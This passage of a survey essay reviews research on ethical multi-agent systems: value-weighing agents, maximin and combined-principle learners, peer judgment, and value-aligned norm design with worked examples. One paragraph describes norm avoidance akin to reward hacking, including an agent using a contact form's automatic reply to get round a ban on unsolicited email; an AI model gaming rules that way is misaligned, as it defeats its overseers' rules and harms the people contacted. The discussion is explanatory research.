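| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Worst experience is the lowest utility anyone got in an interaction, and fairness is the reciprocal of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. Elessar did best on both of these and on the mean. Compared with consulting only the user, the mean rose by about 6% and the worst experience was half as bad. These figures are for people, so the method helped the worst-off person here even though *R* applies to single values.

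The researchers also simulated societies in which most people were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. In all three, Elessar had the highest fairness and the least bad worst experience. In the casual society, majority voting had a slightly higher mean, 1.387 against 1.383, but its worst experience was −0.921 against Elessar's −0.667. Most people would probably accept such a small drop in the average to spare someone a much worse outcome.

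Elessar's win is less surprising given that the researchers scored the agents on the same kind of preferences that the agents were trying to satisfy. They also gave the agents everyone's preferences. A real Gimli would have to find out how Harold feels about privacy, and if it got his weights wrong, it would protect the wrong things even with the same formulas.

The experiment also has no condition with norms designed for the whole system. The closest is the most restrictive strategy, which resembles a rule of "when in doubt, share less". It did worst on all three measures, even in the cautious society. One likely reason is that keeping a location secret can be harmful in a hurricane. But a designer who had read the survey could have written a better rule, with an exception for emergencies and a requirement to ask companions first. The study shows that weighing companions' values beats ignoring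 them or taking a vote, but not that it beats a good set of norms.

### Learning norms under a maximin rule

Elessar agents take the norms as given. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) study what happens when considerate agents develop their own norms. They object to agents that simply learn norms from what others already do, because a common practice isn't necessarily right. Their RAWL·E agents judge their own actions by maximin, a principle from the philosopher John Rawls.

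Four agents gather berries on a grid. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short ones only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another. They learn by reinforcement, trying actions and coming to prefer those that earn more reward.

After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after. It gives itself a reward of 0.4 if it raised that minimum, and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have done so but did something else. Woodgate and colleagues liken the reward to the happiness of helping and the penalty to guilt. The experiment's penalty for failing to help is more demanding than the penalty in their general definition, which applies when an action lowers the minimum and so mainly discourages harm.

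This changes behaviour because, leaving aside what happens later, it makes helping the worst-off agent more rewarding than eating. An ordinary agent earns 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one to another agent. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 for eating, but the penalty reduces this to 0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off agent instead. For throwing that agent a berry, it earns 0.5 plus the extra 0.4, or 0.9.

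Each agent keeps a record of behaviours in the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and favours those it has used often, recently and with good results. When 90% of the agents share a behaviour, the researchers count it as a norm. One norm that emerged among the RAWL·E agents was to throw a berry when the agent's health was high, it had a fair number of berries and a neighbour was doing badly. RAWL·E societies had more cooperative norms of this kind than ordinary societies, and used them more.

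Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps each. They measured an agent's well-being by estimating how long it could survive on its health and the berries it carried. In the allotments, inequality of well-being, measured by the Gini index, fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The average well-being of the worst-off agent rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and the society's total well-being rose from 51.50 to 59.80.

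The total number of berries eaten rose from 18.94 to 20.60 and the lowest individual amount from 3.79 to 4.50, but neither difference was statistically significant. Inequality in berries eaten fell clearly, from 0.14 to 0.06, so the agents seem to have shared much the same amount of food more evenly. Societies lasted 48.19 steps, up from 47.36, but the effect was negligible.

This is encouraging for the view, because a fair norm emerged without anyone writing it. However, every agent could see how well all the others were doing, and well-being meant the same thing for each of them. No agent was like Harold, who wants something different from what Frank wants. The norm also fits in one sentence, so a designer could have written it at the start. The experiment compares RAWL·E agents with agents that lack the maximin rule, so it doesn't show whether learning the norm was better than being given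 it.

### Combining ethical principles

The alternatives to maximin each give awkward results in some cases. A utilitarian agent may sacrifice a minority for a higher total, and an egalitarian one may prefer an outcome that is equal but worse for everybody, like the six o'clock meeting for Ana and Ben. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) therefore built PriENE agents, which use several principles at once.

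A PriENE agent pursues its own reward, as the egoistic agents in the experiment do. After each action it also checks whether total well-being rose, whether the worst-off agent's well-being rose, and whether well-being became more equal. Each check produces a reward, a penalty or nothing, and the agent adds the average of the three to its own reward. For example, if rewards and penalties are 1, an action that raises the total but harms the worst-off agent and increases inequality gets an average of −1/3, which slightly discourages it. The checks ignore the size of each change, so a tiny gain in the total counts as much as a large loss for the worst-off agent.

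Woodgate and Ajmeri tested these agents in another berry-gathering world, where each agent can collect only one colour of berry and some colours are more plentiful. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps for each of five societies.

| Agents | Total berries | Fewest berries | Most berries | Inequality | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 69.12 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
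| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

PriENE societies had the least inequality and survived longest, and they came second on both the minimum and the total number of berries. The single principles did poorly at their own aims. Maximin agents achieved a minimum of 2.09, barely above the egoists' 2.06, while egalitarian agents achieved 3.23. Maximin agents also produced a higher total than utilitarian agents did. These results are preliminary and come without significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, they suggest that having every agent follow maximin may not be the best way to help a society's worst-off member.

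Woodgate and Ajmeri note that other ways of combining principles may suit other situations. For example, an agent could treat an action as wrong if it violates even one principle. The choice matters because, as Woodgate points out, reasonable people disagree about morality, and building one doctrine into agents may impose it on people who reject it.

### Judging peers as well as weighing their interests

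An agent that weighs other people's values may also need to check whether those people's agents do the same. Cointe and colleagues designed a model for this, Ethicaa, in which an agent judges other agents' actions with the same process it uses to choose its own.

The agent first works out its beliefs and desires, then uses them to determine which actions are possible and which would get it what it wants. It then applies what philosophers call a theory of the good, a set of values and moral rules that mark actions as good or bad. Finally, it applies a theory of the right, a ranked list of principles for deciding what to do when morality, desires and abilities conflict. The two theories can lead to different judgments of the same action. For example, stealing an apple is bad according to most people's moral rules, but many would find it acceptable for a starving orphan to steal one.

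Cointe and colleagues illustrate the process with an old problem for Immanuel Kant's ethics. A man is hiding in a house when his would-be killer arrives, asks the householder where the man is, and threatens to kill the householder too. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he would also like to avoid trouble. He can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. He tests these options against three principles, ranked by importance.

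- The doctrine of double effect permits some acts with bad side effects, if the harm is neither the aim nor the means and there is a serious enough reason. Telling the truth and refusing both pass, but lying fails.
- The second principle is to avoid anything that a moral rule forbids. Only refusing passes.
- The third is to do anything possible that a moral rule or a desire supports. All three options pass.

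The householder therefore refuses to answer. The model has no degrees of desire or rightness, so he can't weigh how much worse being killed for refusing would be than lying.

To judge a peer, the agent reruns the process and checks whether the peer's action is among those judged right. It can do this with different amounts of information. In a blind judgment it uses only its own beliefs and principles, as Robin Hood did when he condemned Little John's gift to Peter. In a partially informed judgment it may substitute the peer's beliefs, moral rules or principles for its own. Substituting moral rules lets an agent judge a doctor by the code of medical ethics without having those duties itself. In a fully informed judgment the agent substitutes all three, and so checks whether the peer lived up to its own standards.

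A peer with terrible principles passes that last kind of judgment if it sticks to them. An agent deciding whom to trust should therefore also compare the peer's principles with its own. The model can do this, but Cointe and colleagues demonstrate it only on a small example with all the relevant beliefs written into the program. They leave open how one agent would learn another's principles in practice.

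An agent could use both models, weighing everybody's interests as in Elessar and judging its peers as in Ethicaa to decide how far to trust what they tell it. One reason to do so, given by Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, is that even a perfectly ethical agent would have to work with others, and nobody can guarantee that they share its ethics or have any.

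### Whether others can exploit considerate agents

Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and call this partly an unavoidable consequence of ethics. Their example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose Harold cares about privacy no more than about anything else, so its true weight is 1. If he says so, Gimli shares the location with everyone, because that option then has both the lowest *S* and the lowest *R*. But if he claims a weight of 4, Gimli shares only with Grace, and Frank loses 5 to spare Harold a loss of 1. With *k* at 0.5, any claimed weight above 3 leads Gimli to make the same choice.

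Frank can exaggerate too. If he doubles his weights for pleasure and recognition, the largest single loss becomes 4 for every option, so only the total matters, and Gimli goes back to telling everyone. Once both of them exaggerate, the agent is responding to whoever is more willing to lie instead of weighing their values.

Negotiation makes the problem worse, because the other side may be trying to get something out of the agent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) discusses agents that deal with a counterparty for a user, such as one that phones a company to negotiate a bill. The person on the other end may flatter or pressure the agent, or invent an emergency. The paper argues that the agent has to stay loyal to its user by protecting the user's private information, holding the user's position and refusing requests the user hasn't authorised. An agent would negotiate poorly if it gave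 the company's wish for a higher payment the same weight as its user's wish for a lower one.

An agent can give weight to what others value and still refuse their requests. It can also count its own user's interests for more than a stranger's. Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues (2025) simulated such agents in disputes over shared privacy. The agents model what the other parties believe and know, and can show empathy when others are in need, but they also defend their own user's privacy. Privacy improved for all parties, and improved further when the agents kept updating their understanding of one another.

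The objection also applies to agents that rely only on their own values. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who put half weight on the other's money was open to exploitation, even though that player did not model the other's values. Any agent that cares about others takes this risk. An agent that models its peers at least has a chance of noticing when their behaviour contradicts what they say they value, as when Harold says he is desperate for privacy but posts his location every day.

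It can then give less weight to what Harold claims. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent uses Ethicaa's kind of judgment to form an image of how ethically the others behave, and uses these images to guide its cooperation with them. This should discourage repeat offenders, but it does little against a stranger who needs to cheat only once. It can also punish the innocent, as Robin Hood would have done if he had stopped cooperating with Little John after the blind judgment.

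The objection is weakest in the cases that most call for considerate agents. Rob Pike and the woman in Charlie's photograph could hardly have exploited an agent they didn't know existed. An agent can safely be generous to bystanders who make no claims on it and more careful with counterparties who do.

How considerate agents would fare among selfish ones is still an open question in this line of work. The Elessar, RAWL·E and PriENE experiments compare whole societies of one type of agent with whole societies of another, and Woodgate and Ajmeri list mixed societies as future work. In the Elessar simulation, people did better on average when all the agents considered companions, since everyone is sometimes the companion. But each user might do even better with a selfish agent in a society of considerate ones, and if enough people chose selfish agents for that reason, the benefit would disappear.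 Ajmeri and colleagues suggest guilt and sanctions as remedies. Guilt restrains only agents built with it, so the society needs sanctions for the rest, and somebody has to design those for the whole system.

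## The view that norms should be designed for the whole system

Only someone with authority over every agent can hold selfish ones accountable for the harm they do, and on most platforms that is the operator. The operator of an online marketplace, for instance, may admit agents from hundreds of firms. It can't read their code or retrain them, so it can't make them weigh a buyer's interests as an Elessar agent would. But it can decide what a listing must disclose, how long an offer stays open and what happens to an agent that breaks a deal.

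In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) argue for designing norms because building values into an agent's reasoning requires full access to the agent, which the host of a platform often lacks. But the host controls the rules and can use them to make good outcomes more likely.

A designer can also deal with harms that no single agent causes. If ten thousand shopping agents each check a shop's prices every second, the shop's website may fail, even though each agent could correctly reason that its own visits make no difference. A limit on visits solves the problem without requiring any agent to care about the shop. Rules also let people know in advance what to expect. The woman hiding from her former partner can read a rule that agents must blur strangers' faces, instead of having to trust the judgement of every agent she passes.

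All of this depends on the designer finding good rules, which requires predicting what a set of rules will do and knowing whether people would want the result.

### Social laws

The first work on this problem was about keeping robots out of each other's way. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposed social laws so that programs by different programmers could coexist. These laws are restrictions on the agents' actions that a designer works out before the system runs. If every corridor in a warehouse is one-way, for example, two robots never meet head-on and never have to negotiate over who backs up. The law must also leave each robot able to do its job, so it can't prevent collisions by banning all movement.

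Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding such a law is, in general, NP-complete. Roughly, a designer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method is sure to find one quickly. If a law can ban any combination of 20 actions in each of three situations, there are 2⁶⁰ possible laws, more than a billion billion. They also identified conditions that make the search manageable.

Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, allow more sophisticated laws, which can depend on what groups of agents can bring about. For example, a law might let a robot enter a junction only if the robots already there can get out. Finding such a law is still NP-complete, so by this measure it is no harder than finding a simpler one.

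Often several laws would work. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) suggested choosing among them by minimality and simplicity, so that a law forbids no more than it has to and is easy to apply. These criteria are sensible for traffic, but they ignore much of what people care about. For example, a minimal and simple one-way system could send every robot past the window of someone trying to sleep.

### Choosing norms from a list

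In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) took values into account when choosing norms, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They assume that a regulator already has a list of candidate norms and wants to pick the best set.

1. The regulator records how the norms are related. Some exclude each other because they can't both be in force. Others are redundant together, because they are interchangeable or because one is a more general version of the other.
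2. The regulator ranks the values that the society holds. The method turns the ranking into weights, so that a value weighs more than those below it.
3. Each norm gets a support score for each value, from −1 if it totally demotes the value to 1 if it totally promotes it.
4. A norm's total is the sum of its support scores, each multiplied by the weight of the value. A set's total is the sum of its norms' totals.
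5. A computer finds the set with the highest total that contains no exclusions or redundancies.

The regulator can also take into account what the norms cost and how many of the proposals the chosen set represents.

Suppose a platform is considering three norms for agents that send email. For now, the regulator counts only what each norm promotes.

| Norm | Value it promotes | Total |
|---|---|---|
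| A: agents may not write to strangers | Privacy | 5 |
| B: agents must say that they are software | Honesty | 4 |
| C: agents may write to anyone, however they like | Free contact | 6 |

Norms A and B are compatible, but C excludes both. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the platform adopts the norm and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to

maximise 5*a* + 4*b* + 6*c*, subject to *a* + *c* ≤ 1 and *b* + *c* ≤ 1.

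Adopting C alone gives 6, and adopting A and B gives 9, so the best set is A and B. A regulator who began with the highest-scoring norm would have adopted C and then had no room for the others.

This is a linear program (the total and the constraints are weighted sums) in which each variable must be 0 or 1. The general problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, but standard software handles it well. On an ordinary desktop, the hardest cases took about 7 seconds with 1,000 norms and 280 seconds with 5,000. Adding values to the problem made little difference. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for public consultations, such as a French website that had collected 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.

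The quality of the answer depends on the scores. Suppose the regulator also subtracts points for the values each norm demotes. If A totally demotes free contact, its total is 5 − 6, or −1. If C totally demotes both privacy and honesty, its total is 6 − 5 − 4, or −3. The platform should then adopt only B.

The 2018 paper's example shows how easily this can go wrong. At an airport, one norm lets everyone cross the border freely, and others make travellers register a passport or fill in a form. The society prefers free movement to safety. The paper's solution is to let everyone cross freely but also make either locals or visitors fill in the form. However, the form rule demotes free movement, so adding it lowers the total, and the best choice should be free crossing alone. The two norms also contradict each other as ordinarily read. The program could combine them only because nobody had listed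 them as mutually exclusive.

### Many small gains against one large one

In the email example, the platform ranks free contact first but adopts two norms that don't support it. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, criticise the 2018 method for this kind of result. In their version of the airport example, free crossing gets 2 points and each safety rule gets 1, so three compatible safety rules outscore free crossing by 3 to 2, even though the society prefers free movement.

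Their alternative uses only rankings. The regulator ranks the values and specifies which values each norm promotes. Norms are then ranked by the most preferred value they promote, with less preferred values breaking ties. To compare two sets of norms, the regulator counts the top-ranked norms in each, and looks at the next rank only if the counts are equal.

A linear program can still handle this ranking. Norms in the lowest rank get a weight of 1, and each higher norm gets a weight one greater than the combined weight of all norms ranked below it. In the email example, B weighs 1, A weighs 2 and C weighs 4, so C now outweighs A and B together by 4 to 3.

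This follows the ranking perhaps too strictly. A norm that helps free contact slightly would be chosen over a hundred norms that greatly improve privacy. People who rank free contact above privacy may mean only that they would give up some privacy for it, and a ranking can't show how much. Numbers can show this, but Serramia and colleagues argue that people make errors when they turn such preferences into numbers. A regulator therefore has to choose between relying on doubtful numbers and ignoring how much each norm achieves.

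The 2020 method also treats every additional compatible norm as an improvement, because it assumes all the candidate norms are beneficial. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, by contrast, wanted laws to restrict agents as little as possible. The 2020 method also can't represent the harm a norm does to other values. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) extends the method so that a regulator can label norms as promoting or demoting values to different degrees, without giving exact numbers.

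### Where support scores come from

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, point out that the 2018 method takes the support scores as given. A regulator who favours a norm could simply give it a high score. In reply, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive the scores from judgements about actions. For each value, someone judges how praiseworthy it is to do the action and how praiseworthy it is not to, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

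support for an obligation = (merit of doing it − merit of not doing it) ÷ 2.

A prohibition's score is the obligation's score with the opposite sign. A permission's score is a fraction of the obligation's, and the regulator chooses the fraction.

Their example is a game in which agents find litter in their way. The society gives civility a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. Cleaning up the litter scores 0.8 for civility and leaving it scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up gets 0.4.

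| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in one's way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all litter one sees | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The society can adopt only one of these, so it should oblige agents to clean up what is in their way. But the weight of 2 is based only on civility ranking above timeliness, and a ranking doesn't determine how much each value should weigh. If civility weighed more than five times as much as timeliness, the society should oblige agents to clean up everything. If the two values weighed the same, it should let them kick the litter aside.

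Surveys can supply better numbers. Serramia and colleagues use the 2017 European Values Study to choose norms on divorce and on adoption by same-sex couples in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, based on two values, religion and permissiveness. They weight religion by the share of people who called it important, which was 31% in Sweden, 72% in Albania and 22% in the Czech Republic. They use religious people's average answers to measure how well each action fits with religion, and non-religious people's average answers to measure how well it fits with permissiveness. The method recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

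Sweden and Albania would each have got the same norms whatever weight religion had, because even religious Swedes judged adoption positively (0.44) and even non-religious Albanians judged it negatively (−0.58). The norms depended on how people judged the actions, which supports the decision to ask about actions as well as values.

The survey question about adoption was whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, which is partly a question of fact. If people are wrong about the facts, the method will recommend the wrong law even if it represents their values perfectly. A norm that fits most people's values may also be unjust to the couples it affects. Combining the values of groups that disagree is a separate problem. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian, that people may be unable to put numbers on how good a norm is, and that somebody has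 to supply the values and the candidate norms.

### Judging norms by their outcomes

Montes and Sierra avoid support scores altogether. Since a norm's alignment depends on its consequences, they have the designer simulate the norm and see what happens. The designer first writes a formula for each value *v*, which scores any state of the system from −1 (strongly opposed to the value) to 1 (strongly in favour). Then

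alignment of a set of norms with *v* = expected score of the final state when those norms are in force.

The norms contain numbers that the designer can adjust, such as a tax rate. A search program looks for the settings with the highest alignment, running the simulation many times to estimate the alignment of each setting it tries.

Montes and Sierra demonstrate this on a society of 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who always try to avoid tax. In each round the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the agents get it back. Four norms govern this process.

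- The tax norm sets a rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest, as a share of the agent's wealth.
- The redistribution norm sets how much of the fund goes to each fifth.
- The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader, up to 50%.
- The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The first value is equality, which they score as 1 minus twice the Gini index of wealth. The second is fairness, meaning that evaders should end up poor, which they score as twice the share of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1. Without any norms, equality scores 0.34 and fairness scores −0.59, since only about a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest fifth.

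The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random sets of norms and simulates each set 500 times, for ten rounds each time. It then repeatedly picks two sets at random, keeps the better one, and blends the sets it kept to make new ones. The table shows the best norms it found for each aim.

| Aim | Equality | Fairness | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth (%) | Chance of detection (%) | Fine (%) |
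|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 44 | 61 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 45 | 56 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 31 | 77 |
| Highest minimum | 0.74 | 0.74 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 45 | 85 |

The equality norms tax everyone at similar rates, which takes more money from the rich, and return it roughly evenly. The fairness norms tax the richest two fifths heavily, because evaders who escape detection tend to become rich, and send 42% of the fund to the middle fifth, where there are few evaders. The poorest fifth pays almost nothing and gets almost nothing back, so evaders who have fallen into it stay there.

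A designer might not have thought of this, which is a good reason to search for norms by computer and to check the results before adopting them.

### What each norm contributes

Montes and Sierra offer two ways to check. One is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide the credit for a joint result among those who produced it. If the norms are added one at a time, each addition can raise or lower the alignment. A norm's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the norms.

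Suppose a system has only two norms, one for detecting tax evaders and one for fining those who are caught. With neither norm, the system's alignment with fairness is 0. Detection alone raises it to 0.2, because evaders who are caught pay their tax. The fine alone leaves it at 0, because nobody is caught. Both together raise it to 0.6. Detection therefore contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The fine contributes 0 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the total improvement of 0.6.

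In the tax society, the Shapley values for the equality norms and the fairness norms were as follows.

| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Tax rates produce nearly all the gain in equality. Redistribution increases fairness as much as catching or fining evaders does, although it applies to everyone.

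These results also count against choosing norms from a list by adding up their scores. That method works only if a norm contributes the same amount whichever other norms are in force, but the contribution of a fine depends on detection. Montes and Sierra found that adding another norm to some combinations of the fairness norms even lowers their score. A regulator using the 2018 method could treat "detect and fine" as a single norm, but would have to know in advance which norms depend on each other.

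The other check is value compatibility. Two values are compatible to degree *d* under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least *d*. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the equality norms but to degree 0.60 under the fairness norms, so a designer who can pursue only one of these values should probably choose fairness.

The last row of the earlier table shows the norms that make the two values as compatible as possible, at 0.74. Choosing norms this way applies maximin to values instead of people. Montes and Sierra concede that this is only a modest improvement on the 0.71 that the search reached by maximising the product of the scores. Maximising the product gives much more fairness and only slightly less equality.

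### What the formula leaves out

The search promotes whatever the formula measures, which may not be what people meant by the value. The Gini index is the same whether everyone has 100 or everyone has 1. It also doesn't depend on which agents are richer. Under the equality norms, most of the evaders ended up as the richest agents, and the score was still 0.95 because the gaps were small.

The fairness formula has a similar problem, since it is based only on the evaders. At most ten of the 40 agents in the poorest fifth are evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck in a group that gets almost nothing from the fund, which many people would call unfair.

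The best reply is that the designer can see the problem and fix it. Montes and Sierra intend designers to examine the norms, change the formulas and search again until the result is acceptable. Anyone can also read a formula and object to it, which they can't do with the values of a language model. But the designer has to notice what is missing, which is easy in the tax society because there are only 200 agents and wealth is all they have.

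People may also disagree about what the value means. Sierra and colleagues account for this by defining alignment relative to a particular person. They average how much that person prefers each new state to the previous one, with respect to the value, over every step of every simulated run. If the preference is just the rise in some score, the scores in between cancel out and only the first and last states matter. For runs that start in the same state and have the same length, this definition then ranks norms in the same order as Montes and Sierra's. The two rankings can differ when the preference is more complicated.

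Sierra and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two possible taxes. The table shows what the players keep in each round.

| | Both cooperate | One defects (defector / cooperator) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6 each | 9 / 0 | 3 each |
| Incremental tax | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 3 each |
| Tax of one third | 4 each | 6 / 0 | 2 each |

They try four readings of "equality". The first person wants the players' total gains to be as equal as possible. The second wants this only if their own gain doesn't fall, and the third wants a higher gain for themselves only if equality doesn't fall. The fourth simply wants more for themselves, which is not really equality. If the person always cooperates and the other player chooses at random, the incremental tax is the best aligned of the three options on the first reading and the worst on the fourth. On the other two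 readings, all three options are equally aligned.

The incremental tax also has a drawback that none of these readings captures. It leaves two cooperators with exactly as much as two defectors, so it removes the benefit of cooperating. The simulation can't show how players would react, because its simulated players don't respond to the tax.

### When agents do not obey

The agents in the tax society don't respond to the norms either. The ten evaders always try to evade and the other 190 agents always pay, whatever the rates, so a higher fine can't deter anyone and a higher tax can't tempt an honest agent to cheat. Montes and Sierra chose this to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents decide.

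Going by their figures, it seems to matter a great deal. Suppose an agent cares only about its expected wealth after one round of tax. If it pays, it loses a fraction *t* of its wealth, where *t* is the tax rate. If it evades, its average loss is the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught, which is the tax plus the fine, up to everything it owns. Under the equality norms, an agent in the fifth with the highest rate loses 35% of its wealth by paying and about 42% on average by evading, so it should pay. Agents in the other four fifths should also pay.

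Under the norms that maximise the product, an agent in the second-poorest fifth loses 79% by paying and 31% on average by evading. Everyone outside the poorest fifth would do better to evade under these norms, as would the richest two fifths under the fairness norms. Evading is always better on average when the tax rate is above 50%, because the chance of detection can't exceed one half. If the agents could choose, these norms would probably produce far more evaders than the ten they were meant to punish.

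A designer could solve this by searching only among norms that agents have reason to obey. The theory of social laws assumed that agents would obey the designer, but agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. Tennenholtz (1998) therefore studied stable social laws, which make it irrational for an agent to deviate. In the tax society, a designer could require that evading tax costs at least as much on average as paying it.

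Regimentation is another option, and Montes and Sierra note that it is often feasible in virtual environments. For example, a marketplace can deduct its fee before passing on a payment, so sellers cannot evade the fee.

To design a stable norm, however, even a designer who never looks inside an agent needs some model of what agents value in order to predict what they will do. The test above, for example, works for agents that want to keep their money, but not for one that evades tax on principle. Building such a model is still easier than what Elessar requires, because the designer can use estimates for the whole population and doesn't need to know how Harold in particular feels about privacy.

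Agents may also follow the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, where a learning agent scores well without doing what its designer wanted. An agent can avoid a norm by creating circumstances in which it no longer applies. For example, the AI Village bans emailing anyone who has not written first. An agent could fill in a contact form on someone's website, receive an automatic reply, and then treat that person as having written.

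A designer can close this loophole by not counting automatic replies, but an agent that learns by trial and error may find another. Alcaraz proposes ways to train such agents so that they don't learn to avoid norms. These methods would help the firms that build agents, but a marketplace that can't retrain the agents using it has to rely on better rules and on watching for abuse.

### Revising norms in use

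A designer is unlikely to foresee every loophole, so some researchers let the norms change while the system runs. Montes and Sierra cite work by Javier Morales and colleagues on refining the norms of an open system as it operates. In later work, the same group looks for norms that remain stable as agents adapt their behaviour.

Revision also requires people to understand why the current norms are in force. Serramia and colleagues suggest that a future version of their 2023 method could provide explanations of why a norm was left out and what change in the scores or the society's preferences would have led to its inclusion. A seller who objects to a marketplace rule could then dispute a particular number used to select it.

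The simulations can be slow to redo. The tax society has only 12 numbers to set, but each round of the search takes about 50,000 simulated runs, and Montes and Sierra have not yet worked out how the computation grows with the size of the system. An operator may therefore prefer to patch one rule at a time, as the Village's organisers did. This is risky because, as the Shapley values show, changing one norm can alter what the others achieve.

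An operator can see which rules agents break, but often not why. Sellers may miss a deadline because they are careless or because their suppliers can't meet it, and only carelessness justifies a larger fine. The agents and the people they act for usually know the cause, which is a reason to give them a say in how the rules change.

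## The view that agents should choose and revise their norms together

Members of a system are often the first to notice that a rule has outlived its purpose. A vaccination requirement introduced for a pandemic loses its point afterwards, but in most systems it stays in force until a designer repeals it. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) describes the designer's task as tedious and error-prone, because it involves searching long logs of the agents' behaviour for problems. An agent that has just run into a useless rule already knows what it was trying to do and what stopped it. The subtitle of De Vos's 2025 talk, *Evolving Normative Systems*, presents the choice as adapting or becoming irrelevant.

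An agent that understands its principal's values can judge whether a rule deserves support, as well as report obstacles. Montes and colleagues add that human communities have lasted when their members followed clear rules of their own making. Morris-Martin and colleagues likewise appeal to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose principles for designing institutions include letting members take part in decisions and fitting rules to local conditions. This evidence is about people, who suffer the effects of bad rules themselves. With software agents, the principals suffer those effects, so the argument applies only if the agents represent their principals well.

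### How an agent could assess a norm

Montes and colleagues propose that designers give agents values, a way to evaluate norms and a way to agree on them, instead of writing the norms directly.

1. A person gives the agent a graded goal for each value, with a threshold for what is good enough. Two agents may have different goals for the same value.
2. The agent predicts what would happen if a proposed norm were in force, by formal reasoning or by simulation. Norms matter here because their rewards and penalties make some outcomes more likely than others.
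3. It scores the likely outcome against each of its goals to find the norm's alignment with its values.
4. The agents settle on one set of norms for everyone by voting, argument or negotiation.

The second and third steps resemble the outcome-based search that Montes and Sierra assigned to a designer, except that every member does the scoring.

Suppose a marketplace has to decide what to do about late deliveries. Its members' agents run the same simulation and get these results.

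| Norm | Deliveries on time | Blameless sellers who escape a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fine every late delivery | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Fine unless the supplier was late | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| No fines | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first column measures reliability and the second fairness. Forty agents represent buyers and have thresholds of 0.9 for reliability and 0.3 for fairness, so only the strict fine satisfies them. Twenty-five agents represent large sellers and want at least 0.8 on both, which only the fine with an exception achieves. Thirty-five agents represent small sellers and want 0.6 and 0.9, so they support having no fines. If each agent votes for the norm that meets its thresholds, the strict fine wins with 40 votes. In a vote between only the two fines, the fine with an exception would win by 60 to 40, because it is much closer than the strict fine to what the small sellers want. The agents' values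 and predictions are the same in both votes, so the voting procedure decides which norm is chosen.

Choosing norms by argument might produce yet another result. Alcaraz describes Jiminy, an architecture in which stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement each contribute arguments about what an agent may do. A good objection can succeed there even if only one party raises it. The small sellers could object that the strict fine punishes them for their suppliers' delays, and the buyers would have to answer that objection, however many buyers there were.

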